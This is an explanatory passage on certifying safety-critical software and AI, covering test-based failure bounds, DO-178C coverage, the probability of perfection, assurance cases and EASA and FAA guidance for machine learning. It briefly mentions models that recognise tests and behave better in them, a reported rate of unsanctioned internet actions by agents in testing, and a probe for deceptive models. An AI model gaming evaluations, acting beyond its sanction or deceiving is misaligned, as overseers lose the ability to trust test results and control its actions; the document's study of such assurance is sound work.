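To bring the bound down to one failure per day, a developer needs to test three times as many prompts as users send in a day, without seeing a failure. For one failure per year, it needs three times a year's traffic, or about a trillion prompts. A thousand failures a day may be tolerable if the model gets a state capital wrong each time, but not if it gives working advice on making a weapon.

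Someone also has to judge the answers, which is the oracle problem again. People could hardly read 3 million answers carefully, so a developer would probably use another model as the judge. If the judge missed half of all failures at random, the bound would only double. But if it always missed one kind of failure, no number of prompts would reveal it.

Making the test match the operational profile is harder still. The bound of 10⁻⁶ holds only if the test prompts are a random sample of what users will send. Suppose the sample represents 99.9% of real use perfectly but leaves out the other 0.1%, perhaps because those users write in a language the testers forgot. The model might fail on every missing prompt, so without another argument about those prompts, the bound on the overall failure rate is about one in 1,000. Running more of the same tests will not lower it. Even if the prompts were representative,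 the results would not reflect real use if the model recognised tests and behaved better in them.

Models and the ways people use them also change after release. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more testing such changes could require for vehicles. Suppose a vehicle has just completed its 69 million clean miles in one city, and the company wants to use it in another. If the assessor is 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous, supporting the same claim there takes about 19 million more clean miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it takes about 170 million, more than the original test. The same figures apply when the company replaces the software with a version that is probably no worse. A developer that releases a new model every few months would need more testing each time.

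### Proposals for certifying language models

Several groups have recently tried to turn model testing into reliability claims. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, under a stated pattern of use called the operational profile. The method divides use into domains, such as law and coding, and then into subdomains, such as Python and C++. It weights each by its share of real use and uses results from one subdomain to inform estimates for related ones. Because it starts from a set of priors rather than a single one, it returns a range of reliability estimates.

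This method is closer to engineering practice than a benchmark score, which usually ignores how people will use the model. But it assumes that tasks are independent and that each begins in a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that agents, whose memory and tools link one task to the next, need a different approach. Independence may matter a good deal even for simpler systems. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly affected conservative estimates.

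A narrower proposal avoids the problem of the profile by certifying one prompt at a time. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that samples many answers to the same prompt and keeps a running bound on the probability that an answer violates a requirement. The bound is valid no matter when sampling stops. This could be useful for a very important prompt, but the certificate covers only that prompt.

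Rates of rare harms are hard to estimate even with a fixed set of prompts. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if a sample contains no harmful outputs, the standard confidence interval has a lower limit of zero. Unless the sample is extremely large, the interval then cannot distinguish a model that never produces harm from one that rarely does.

Levy and Perl aim for aviation's 10⁻⁹ in their braking example, although they report no measured failure rate for it. They say that a developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. They do not give the number. For a bound of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, even if the estimated failure rate is zero, it is

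n = ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a billion samples a second, the sampling that Hoeffding's inequality requires would take about 73 years. The zero-failure bound needs only 4.6 billion trials for the same claim, so Hoeffding's inequality is poorly suited to rates this low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative, and that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and certify an unsafe system.

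For agents, the calculation depends on more than the number of clean tests. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers evaluations that divide a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. If the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, the record is still compatible, at 97.5% confidence, with a success probability of about 9% at every milestone.

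What we can conclude about deployment from the 40 tests depends on whether the agent loses its progress when an attempt fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, which is very unlikely at 9% each. The tests then support a claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support that claim for only 10 attempts.

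Both figures depend on the assumption that, whatever has happened before, the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than it was in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the evaluation does not check this, and that a limit on the average probability is not enough. Suppose a task has two milestones, and conditions happen to suit the agent in one campaign out of 100, so that every attempt succeeds, while every attempt fails in the other 99. Separate tests would show a 1% success rate at each milestone. An evaluator who treated attempts as independent would expect the agent to complete both milestones in two attempts once in 10,000 campaigns, but it would actually do so once in 100.

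### Misbehaviour rates measured in 2026

Current models can misbehave often enough for small tests to reveal it. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval would be roughly 4% to 15%. The test conditions differed from normal use, so the rate in any particular deployment may be higher or lower. If no such actions had occurred in the 122 runs, the results would have supported an upper bound of about 2.5%, and only for the test conditions.

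## How do engineers justify software claims that tests cannot measure?

Aviation engineers check in great detail that flight-control software meets its requirements, and they check more when a failure would be worse. This gives them evidence about correctness, but the limit they have to meet is a failure rate of less than once in a billion hours, which they do not try to measure. The most developed attempt to connect correctness to a failure rate is an idea called the probability of perfection.

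### Checking a program against its requirements

The checks come from DO-178C. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* accepts the standard as a way to comply with the agency's rules and says that applicants should satisfy every objective for the software's level. The level depends on the failure condition the software could contribute to: catastrophic for Level A, hazardous for B, major for C and minor for D. Level E is for software with no effect on safety.

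A simplified example is a program that raises the ground spoilers, panels that destroy the wing's lift after landing. Raising them in flight could be catastrophic, so the program in this example is assumed to be at Level A. The systems engineers require it to raise the spoilers only if the left or right wheels carry weight and the pilot has armed the system. The software team then writes more detailed requirements, such as how long a sensor must detect weight before the program acts. This delay was not in the original requirement and might create a new hazard, so the team refers it back to the systems engineers. *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software* (Rushby, 2013) describes this step.

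The team must also trace each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests that check the code, and the results of those tests. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, explain that this shows that the code fulfils every requirement and contains nothing extraneous. If a programmer left in a debugging command that raises the spoilers, tests based on the requirements might never trigger it, but anyone tracing the code back would find that no requirement calls for it. Durand and colleagues point out that engineers cannot trace a neural network's learned weights to requirements in this way.

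Engineers review the work at each stage instead of waiting for the finished program. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) say in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that adding quality at the end by testing is impractical. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the methods are quite elementary. They are mainly code reviews, testing and static analysis (automated inspection of the code without running it), with very little formal proof, and they are slow and expensive.

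Engineers derive the tests from the requirements, because a test based only on the code could repeat the programmer's misunderstanding. The standard also requires independence for some objectives. Ansys, a maker of engineering software, explains this as verification by someone who did not produce the item.

### Modified condition/decision coverage

A program can pass all its tests even if some of its code has never run. Engineers therefore measure structural coverage, or how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. Decision coverage also requires every decision to come out both true and false. DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, requires decision coverage at Level B and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at Level A. MC/DC shows that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

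The spoiler program makes the decision

(A or B) and C

where A means weight on the left wheels, B means weight on the right wheels, and C means that the pilot has armed the system. Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, would give every condition and the decision both values, as Verifysoft's *Modified condition/decision coverage* shows for the same expression. But a program that wrongly waited for weight on both sides would pass them. So would a program that ignored the wheels and raised the spoilers whenever the pilot armed them.

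Four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | A: left wheels | B: right wheels | C: armed | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | True | Raise |
| 2 | False | False | True | Keep down |
| 3 | False | True | True | Raise |
| 4 | True | False | False | Keep down |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 2 and 3 only in B, and tests 1 and 4 only in C. The result changes in each pair. The program that waits for both sides fails tests 1 and 3, and the program that ignores the wheels fails test 2.

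Testing every combination of three conditions would take eight tests, which is still practical. For n conditions it takes 2ⁿ tests, while MC/DC needs at least n + 1, according to LDRA, a company that sells testing tools. With ten conditions, testing every combination takes 1,024 tests, while MC/DC needs at least 11.

MC/DC can still miss a mistake. If the programmer wrote "either A or B but not both", the program would pass all four tests with full coverage, but keep the spoilers down in an ordinary landing with weight on both sides. A tester working from the requirements would almost certainly try an ordinary landing, so it makes sense to use coverage to check tests based on the requirements, not to replace them.

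The four tests also provide almost no evidence of how often the program fails, since an engineer picked them to exercise its logic and did not sample them from the operational profile. Hayhurst and colleagues say that the statistical methods used for physical devices do not work for software, and that this contributes to the reliance on coverage. Engineers usually measure coverage with another program, which may need qualification under a companion standard, DO-330.

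### The puzzle of the extra objectives

The number of objectives rises with the level. In the table below, the DO-178B figures come from Rushby, and the DO-178C figures come from Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Associated rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
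| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 28 | 26 | 5 |

Another Rapita publication, *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, puts 43 of the 71 objectives under verification.

Rushby asks why these extra objectives should make failures so much rarer. Under DO-178B, software must meet eight more objectives to be acceptable where the failure-rate limit is 10⁻⁷ rather than 10⁻⁵, and one further objective, MC/DC, to be acceptable where it is 10⁻⁹. The same question applies to DO-178C, which adds seven objectives at the first step and two at the second. The standard disclaims any implied failure rate, but aircraft makers still use Level A software where the limit is 10⁻⁹.

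Rushby argues that the extra work of checking a program makes engineers more confident that it is correct, and that they can express this confidence as a probability. The work does not make the program "more correct", because a program is either correct or not.

### The probability of perfection

In 2000, the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood suggested that engineers should claim that critical software is possibly perfect. A perfect program never has a critical failure, however long it is used. Perfection differs from correctness, because a correct program only meets its written requirements, and those can be wrong.

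Rushby illustrates the difference with an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005. Two engines lost power, and the crew landed at Amsterdam after finding some fuel tanks critically low. The aircraft had two fuel-control computers, which compared their condition so that the healthier one could send commands. Both had faults, and the comparison selected a computer that could no longer send commands. The backups stayed off because at least one computer had not failed completely. Rushby classes the software as correct but imperfect.

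A probability of perfection leads to a limit on the probability of failure. For a randomly chosen demand,

P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect)

A perfect program cannot fail, so the first term is zero. In the worst case, an imperfect program fails every time, which makes P(fails | imperfect) equal to 1. Therefore

P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect)

The result depends on only two conditions. The first term must be zero, so perfection has to include the right requirements; a proof that the program meets its specification is not enough. The assessor must also be able to justify the probability of imperfection, which is much harder.

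The bound is weak for a single demand. An assessor who is 99% sure that a program is perfect can claim only that it fails on fewer than one demand in 100. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, found that the same thing happens with less ambitious claims. If an assessor has a doubt of x that the failure probability is below y, the most pessimistic reading gives a failure probability of

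x + y − xy

Someone who is 99% confident that a system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁵ can therefore claim a bound of only about 10⁻², because there is a 1% chance that they are wrong and the system might then always fail. If the claim is that the system is perfect, the claimed failure probability y is zero and the bound is the assessor's doubt x, as before. To reach 10⁻⁹ with this argument alone, that doubt would have to be one in a billion.

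The bound compares better over a long period. If a catastrophic condition has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet that flies 10⁷ hours has about a 1% chance of ever experiencing it. If the assessor is 99% sure that the software is perfect, the chance that it ever fails is also at most 1%, no matter how long the fleet flies. So 99% confidence might be enough to claim that no failure will occur in the life of the fleet. The two risks still differ, because an imperfect program could fail in the first week and then keep failing on every aircraft.

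Assessors can improve the bound by also estimating how often an imperfect program would fail. Rushby says that nuclear assessors traditionally assume protection software is imperfect and test it to a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, at great expense. If the development process justified even a 90% probability of perfection, testing to 10⁻³ would support the same overall claim with about a tenth of the tests. The assessor needs a more conservative calculation if their beliefs about the two probabilities are not independent.

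### A complex channel with a simple backup

The idea is most useful when a system has two channels and either one can make it safe. Britain's Sizewell B reactor has a primary protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler, hard-wired secondary system. Bishop and colleagues recount that the primary system originally had to achieve a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant's safety case then found that 10⁻³ was enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for the secondary system. The regulators accepted that figure, and later testing supported it.

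If both channels are complex, engineers cannot multiply the channels' failure probabilities to get the probability that both fail. A demand that defeats one channel is probably a difficult one, so the other is more likely to fail on it too. Two channels that each fail on one demand in 1,000 will generally fail together more often than once in a million demands, but engineers cannot easily find out how much more often.

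Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show that multiplication is legitimate if one channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The system can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect. To be conservative, they assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

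where p_A is the probability that A fails on a demand and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect. The multiplication works because B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B, the same for every demand. Once p_A is known, learning that B has a flaw somewhere does not make A more or less likely to fail this time.

This requires that a perfect B can always bring the system to safety by itself, and that the channels share as little machinery as possible. The value of p_A must come from evidence that reflects real use, such as random testing, which can support values down to about 10⁻⁴. Evidence for a small p_B could include a formal specification and a proof that the program meets it. If anyone later finds a fault in B, the claim of perfection no longer holds, and Littlewood and Rushby say that the whole channel must be replaced.

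The assessor doesn't know p_A and p_B, though, and may have beliefs about them that are linked. If channel A fails in testing, the assessor may start to wonder whether the developers understood the requirements for either channel. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability, C, that a common fault defeats both. The bound is then approximately

C + P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's own probabilities. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible, conservative value for C. This makes a large difference. Rushby had earlier given an example with 10⁻⁴ for each channel, for a total of 10⁻⁸. With C included, the total is about 10⁻⁵, almost all of it from doubts that better work on either channel would not remove. To get near 10⁻⁹, the assessor would have to claim almost complete certainty that the channels share no mistake.

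In the same example, Rushby divides the 10⁻⁴ for the simple channel among the ways a formal proof could mislead. Most of it covers the risk that engineers wrote the specification incorrectly or left something out of the analysis. Only about 10⁻⁵ covers a fault in the proof software, the risk that non-specialists tend to worry about most.

Aircraft often use a variant in which a simple monitor checks a complex system and can shut it down. Aviation guidance suggests that a Level C system with a Level A monitor can take the place of a Level A system, and Rushby thinks the two-channel result may justify this. For example, a system that fails 10⁻⁵ times an hour and a monitor with a 10⁻⁴ probability of imperfection would give a combined rate of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, before any allowance for faults they share. A monitor can also cause trouble by acting when it shouldn't, as on an American Airlines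 A300 in 1997, when the flight displays rebooted while the crew was trying to regain control.

### Assurance cases

Engineers must still justify the probability of perfection, and counting completed objectives does not do that. An assurance case sets out the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. Rushby presumes that the DO-178C committee worked out this reasoning in its meetings, but no documented argument accompanies the objectives, so he finds it unclear what some of the evidence is for, including MC/DC test coverage.

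Bloomfield and Rushby advocate a stricter form called Assurance 2.0, which builds the argument from five kinds of step. For the spoiler program, an engineer might begin with the claim that it is safe. Concretion makes this claim precise, for example by stating that the program never raises the spoilers in flight. Decomposition divides the claim into parts, perhaps one for each hazard. Substitution replaces a claim with another that implies it, such as a claim about the source code in place of one about the compiled program. Calculation derives one figure from others, as in the two-channel formula. Evidence incorporation connects a claim to the test, review or analysis that supports it.

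Each step should normally be deductive, meaning the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. This often requires a side-claim. For instance, dividing the spoiler claim by hazard requires the side-claim that the list of hazards is complete.

Assurance 2.0 also separates what engineers measured from what they want to conclude. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers measure that the tests achieved MC/DC and found no errors, and the useful conclusion is that the program has no unreachable code. Even that conclusion is much weaker than a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Getting from the measurement to the conclusion requires a justified theory, which Bloomfield and Rushby say current AI evaluation lacks. A developer has the same problem when a probe raises no flags on a test set and they want to conclude that the model is not deceiving anyone.

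To judge how much a piece of evidence E supports a claim C, they recommend measures such as

log [P(E | C) ÷ P(E | not C)]

The ratio in brackets is how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. When the hypothetical deception probe raises no flag, the ratio is 9.8 if the probe's miss rate is 10%, but only about two if its miss rate is 50%.

Engineers challenge the case with defeaters, which are claims that cast doubt on some part of it. A defeater for the spoiler program might be that a faulty sensor could report weight on the wheels during flight. The engineers must refute it, change the design, or accept it openly as a small remaining risk. They keep refuted defeaters in the file so later reviewers can see how the team answered them.

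The finished argument must be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. People have to judge whether a case meets this standard, and they can consider only the possibilities they think of. Rushby acknowledges that there seems to be no way to prove that a list of hazards is complete.

### What the accident record supports

Bloomfield and Rushby attribute modern aircraft accidents to faulty requirements rather than faulty verification, which suggests that aviation's methods are weakest at anticipating hazards. They call the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 a typical but egregious example.

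A simplified version of the MCAS requirement shows why verification would not have helped. Suppose the requirement was to push the nose down when the angle-of-attack sensor reports that the nose is too high. A tester feeds in a high reading, the program commands the nose down, and the test passes. The code traces to the requirement, and test coverage can be complete. None of these checks covers what happens if the sensor is wrong. Examining that case is part of hazard analysis, and the result should have changed the requirement before anyone wrote the code.

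The two kinds of mistake are not always this easy to tell apart. In his slides, Rushby counts an incident as a requirements problem even when the system requirements were right and the software requirements failed to reproduce their intent. Checking software requirements against system requirements is arguably verification, so aviation's verification record may be slightly worse than it looks.

Critics of process-based standards object that little evidence links the standards' objectives to failure rates. Rushby concedes that some standards impose objectives with little evidence that they work. Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers know methods such as static analysis and testing improve software, but usually know very little about how much they help on average and generally nothing about how much they help a particular system. Bishop and colleagues question how much confidence a regulator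 should place in a claim of 10⁻⁹ that rests on adherence to guidelines.

The main reply is that the software has performed well in service. In 2013, Rushby said that no aircraft had crashed because of software, and that aircraft had flown enough hours to support a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ or even 10⁻⁸ per hour. Under the zero-failure rule from the previous section, supporting a rate of 10⁻⁸ would require about 300 million hours without a failure.

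Rushby offers two explanations for this record and says he does not know which is true. The first is that DO-178B delivered software with a probability of imperfection below 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁸. The second is based on several software incidents that did not end in a crash, which suggest an actual failure rate of around 10⁻⁷. The standard may then have achieved a probability of imperfection of only 10⁻⁴, and the extensive testing of whole aircraft, for which manufacturers claim no credit, may have supplied the other factor of 1,000.

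The 737 crashes weaken the first explanation. Verification may have worked perfectly, but Rushby's definition of perfection includes having the right requirements, so the MCAS software was imperfect. A claim of perfection is easier to defend for a simple monitor, whose few requirements come directly from the safety case. Both explanations also depend on evidence from years of flying after certification, but Rushby notes that regulators need an assessment beforehand.

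## What do aviation regulators ask of machine learning?

Aviation's software process relies on engineers being able to explain every part of a design, which nobody can yet do for a large trained network. EASA has therefore drafted guidance that replaces part of the process with checks on data and training, while the FAA is working out its requirements project by project. Neither agency requires anyone to understand how a network works inside before approving it. Both want to start with functions whose failure would do limited harm.

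### Where the software process breaks down

A neural network that detects other aircraft in pictures from an onboard camera might be required to find any aircraft within three kilometres. For an ordinary program, engineers would divide this requirement into low-level requirements, each detailed enough for a programmer to turn into code, and trace the code back to those requirements.

A trained network has no such requirements. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) treats the learned network itself as the lowest level of detail, and that network may consist of thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic. An engineer cannot tell which part of the three-kilometre requirement a given weight fulfils. Engineers also cannot use tracing to show that the network does nothing extra, because a network that had learned to rely on condensation trails would contain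 no extra line of code for a reviewer to find.

Engineers can still measure structural coverage, but it tells them very little. Most of a network's code multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. In a common design, each unit then outputs

max(0, s)

where s is its sum. The only decision here is whether s is greater than zero. One photograph will almost certainly produce some positive sums and some negative ones, so a single test can achieve full MC/DC of this code. It would do so even if the weights were random, because a trained network and an untrained one run the same code.

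Failure analysis has a similar gap. Engineers normally list the ways a component can fail and work out the effect of each. The FAA warns that engineers may not be able to identify a network's anomalous behaviour in advance, and suggests extensive stress testing of the component, the system and the whole aircraft. Such testing can find common failures, but Butler and Finelli calculated that it cannot find very rare ones.

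DO-178C is still useful for checking how a trained model is implemented. The FAA treats the model as a mathematical function and regards putting that function into software and hardware as "entirely traditional" work. Ordinary methods can therefore show that the flight computer calculates the function correctly, but not that it is the right function.

### Authority and criticality

EASA's main guidance is the second issue of its Concept Paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024. It covers aircraft and flight operations, air traffic management, maintenance, training, aerodromes and environmental protection. EASA describes it as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance, but applicants can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist.

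EASA sorts systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, a person makes every decision and carries out every action. The traffic detector would be at Level 1A if it only marked other aircraft on a display, and at Level 1B if it also suggested which way to turn. A Level 2 system can choose and carry out actions itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. The designers fix the division of tasks beforehand at Level 2A, while at Level 2B the division can change during the flight. In EASA's example of Level 2B, the system manages speed during a descent while the pilot handles the aircraft's attitude and trim. A Level 3 system has full authority, with a person monitoring it remotely at Level 3A and nobody involved at Level 3B. The second issue does not cover Level 3.

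These levels do not measure how much harm a failure could do, and a system that only advises the pilot might still contribute to a collision. EASA therefore also uses the ordinary assurance levels, from A (the highest) to D. For now, it will accept airborne networks trained on labelled examples only at Levels C and D, and those trained on unlabelled data only at Level D. It says that operational experience is still limited and that it lacks agreed ways to meet some of the harder objectives at the highest levels.

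Levels C and D are for major and minor failure conditions, so EASA is keeping networks out of the functions where aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ applies. It has therefore not yet had to ask anyone to show that a network meets that limit.

EASA also does not let developers avoid this restriction by lowering the assurance level of the machine-learning part of a system, as engineers can sometimes do for a component when another component protects against its failures. A developer apparently could not add a simple monitor to justify using a network in a Level A function, even though Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel argument might support that design. EASA plans to revisit the restriction as experience grows.

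### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw software development as a V. The left side goes down from requirements to code, and the right side goes back up through verification. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing flight software, adapted this into a W for machine learning, in which engineers verify the model after training it and again after preparing it to run on the aircraft.

The applicant begins with requirements, much as with other software. Under objective CO-04, EASA asks the applicant to describe how people will use the system and in what conditions. Under DA-02, EASA then asks for the requirements on the AI/ML constituent, its term for the network together with the hardware and software that prepare the network's inputs and process its outputs. These requirements include safety, security, functional and operational requirements.

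Objective DA-03 adds the operational design domain, or ODD, which sets out the conditions in which the AI/ML constituent must work. For the traffic detector, the conditions for the whole system might include ranges of altitude, daylight and weather. The ODD adds parameters that matter to the network, such as brightness, contrast and blur from a vibrating camera. The range of one parameter can depend on another. For example, the detector might need to work in haze only at low altitude. If the network does badly in some of the whole system's conditions, engineers can narrow the ODD to exclude them. Occasionally they widen part of the ODD beyond the system's conditions to improve the network's performance.

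*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes the ODD as a key component of a developer's argument. Under DA-07, experts review whether the ODD's parameters and their ranges are correct and complete, but they can miss conditions they don't think of. If nobody considers low sun reflecting off snow, the ODD will omit it and the training data may omit it too. Hazard analysis is also limited by what people think to consider.

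The next step is data management, in which engineers collect and label images and divide them into independent sets for training, validation and testing. Objective DA-04 covers the quality of the data, including its accuracy, labels, origin and protection from corruption. The data must also be complete and representative. An ODD that allows haze does not by itself determine how many of the images should be hazy.

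EASA asks engineers to trace the data from their origin through every processing step. In effect, it has moved some of aviation's traceability requirements from the code to the data. Tracing the data should help an investigator find a batch of wrongly labelled images, but it does not show what the network learned from each image.

The training and test sets should be independent because a network can do well on pictures that closely resemble ones it has already seen. If engineers split alternate frames from one flight between the two sets, the test would be much too easy. EASA expects strict independence for more critical systems but may accept some overlap for less critical ones.

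*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the remaining steps. In learning process management, engineers choose the performance measures, the candidate designs and the computing environment. During training, they compare candidates on the validation data and pick the best. They then run the chosen model on the test data, study its failures and pass the results to the safety assessment. Cima and colleagues warn that testing several models on the same test data can invalidate the result unless engineers carefully control this reuse. The best of 100 models may have scored well on those images by chance.

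The engineers next convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the one used for training. They check the model's speed, memory use and accuracy again, since the conversion may have changed its behaviour. A separate check covers whether the team used the data correctly throughout and whether the data met the requirements. Finally, the engineers use traditional methods to verify the whole system against its original requirements.

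As Cima and colleagues describe them, these checks mainly cover data and performance. An engineer could complete them without finding out how the network recognises an aircraft.

### Evidence that the model will keep working

EASA defines learning assurance as the planned actions that give adequate confidence that errors in a learning process "have been identified and corrected". The resulting network must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance. It must also generalise well enough to work on new data, and be robust enough to keep working in all foreseeable conditions, such as when the camera shakes.

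Objective LM-04 concerns generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network may do on new data than on the data engineers already have. Suppose the traffic detector misses the aircraft in 1% of 10,000 independent test images. Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl also use, gives

true miss rate ≤ 0.01 + √(ln 20 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.022

at 95% confidence. The detector should therefore miss no more than about 2.2% of aircraft in new images from the same source.

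The bound holds only if the tests are independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 10,000 in less than six minutes, but pictures of one aircraft against one sky are not 10,000 independent tests. The bound also covers only images like those in the test set. Cima and colleagues say that any guarantee on unseen data requires the inputs to match the distribution identified during development, so they consider monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs while the system is running.

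Engineers can't read a failure rate per flight hour directly from a bound on the miss rate, even a sound one. At 30 pictures a second, a detector that always had an aircraft in view and missed 2.2% of the time would miss it about 2,400 times an hour. Most of these misses might be harmless, because the system can track an aircraft from one picture to the next and fill in the gaps. But a network that misses a white aircraft against a cloud will probably miss it in the next picture as well. Engineers therefore can't calculate the chance of ten misses in a row by treating them as independent, which would give 0.022¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. To get a credible failure rate, they would need evidence about how often such runs of misses happen.

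EASA connects its objectives to failure rates mainly through the safety assessment of the whole system. That assessment grades possible failures, and the grades determine the assurance level. DA-02 then passes requirements for performance and reliability down to the AI/ML constituent. EASA's definition of learning assurance contains no number because the required performance varies by system. As with DO-178C, completing the process does not by itself establish a failure rate.

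EASA acknowledges that current technology may not be good enough to meet some of its objectives. It oversaw MLEAP, a two-year research project in which Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for concrete ways to meet the objectives, and it has published the final report. The project examined generalisation, robustness, and whether data are complete and representative, the areas where a bound like the one above most needs support.

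### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA considers explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system. It defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how the system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. The suitable detail and timing depend on who receives the information.

| Who needs the explanation | What it is for |
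|---|---|
| Developers | Connecting outputs to inputs; finding errors, bias and the model's limits |
| Certification authorities | Supporting approval and oversight |
| Maintenance staff and investigators | Analysing behaviour in service; investigating accidents |
| Pilots and air traffic controllers | Anticipating the system's behaviour, understanding its actions and building trust |

EASA puts its objectives for the first three groups under "development and post-operations explainability", part of AI assurance, and those for pilots and controllers under "operational explainability", part of human factors. The division makes sense because a developer may spend a week investigating why the detector misses white aircraft, while a pilot who receives an alert needs to know within seconds where to look.

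The first category is much broader than interpretability. It includes monitoring whether inputs stay within the ODD, monitoring performance, and recording data for later analysis. Under DA-02, engineers must write requirements for all of these at the start of the project. They can build most of them without examining the network's activations. For example, a flight recorder that stored the camera's pictures and the detector's outputs would help an investigator a good deal, even if no one could explain how the network produced those outputs.

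EASA wants applicants to open the black box "as much as practicable", but it does not require mechanistic understanding. It accepts that opening the box may not be enough to meet all its objectives, in which case the applicant may have to address the remaining risk by other means, which EASA calls "AI safety risk mitigation". One reason EASA gives for explainability is to establish causal relationships between a model's input and output. Engineers can often do this without examining the model's internals, for example by covering part of an image and checking whether an aircraft detector still finds the aircraft.

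White-box evidence could still help. EASA says that developers, certifiers and investigators all want a very detailed view of how the system works inside. If a circuit analysis showed that the traffic detector relied on condensation trails, engineers would know to test it in air too warm or dry for trails to form. But EASA also allows for other ways to meet the need for explanation.

Cima and colleagues also gave explainability a modest role as certification evidence. Their 2020–2021 project examined a visual traffic detector, and one of its aims was to find gaps in learning assurance that explainability could fill, "if any". They surveyed methods that explain a whole system and methods that explain a single output, and identified contributions to both learning assurance and human-machine interaction. Their approach to safety assessment, though, relies mainly on generalisation guarantees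 to support performance, together with runtime monitoring and output filtering.

EASA staff and Daedalean produced the study. Daedalean developed the traffic detector and had a commercial interest in its approval. The study's disclaimer also rules out any expectation about future certification. The study is therefore better evidence of EASA's thinking at the time than of what an applicant could rely on.

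### The FAA's approach

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for networks that no longer change after training. These regulations require a system to perform its intended function, and they limit the risk from its failures. However, the agency lacks an accepted way to show that a network complies. For now, it agrees on criteria with each company in project-specific documents called issue papers, and it plans to turn what it learns into general guidance.

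Like EASA, the FAA wants companies to start with less critical functions. It also considers the type of aircraft. On a small drone, Level D may be appropriate even for a system whose failure could cause a loss of control, since far fewer people are at risk than on an airliner. In 2024, the agency thought that internationally agreed methods for highly critical networks might be possible in three to five years.

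EASA writes of "human-AI teaming", while the FAA tells engineers to treat AI as an algorithm, not a person. In the FAA's view, AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot, because the people who design a system are responsible for it. EASA also keeps people accountable at Levels 1 and 2, so the two approaches probably differ little in practice.

The FAA is exploring a framework called the Overarching Properties, which it developed with NASA and industry. The three properties are intent, correctness and innocuity. Innocuity means, roughly, that nothing in the system beyond its intended behaviour has an unacceptable effect. The FAA calls this the largest challenge for AI. Innocuity is a claim that something is absent, and Barez and colleagues think mechanistic methods are most needed for claims of this kind.

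However, the FAA mentions explainability only briefly, as one of several topics for research. It gives more space to numerical analysis, testing, and monitors that restrict a system's outputs during operation. It also proposes an industry standard for validating some learned systems as black boxes, where that is adequate. An applicant with good interpretability evidence could presumably offer it in an issue paper, but the FAA does not indicate in the roadmap how much weight it would give that evidence.

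### Rules and standards in progress

Most of these documents are not yet binding, and some are still drafts.

| Document | Status by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 as guidance |
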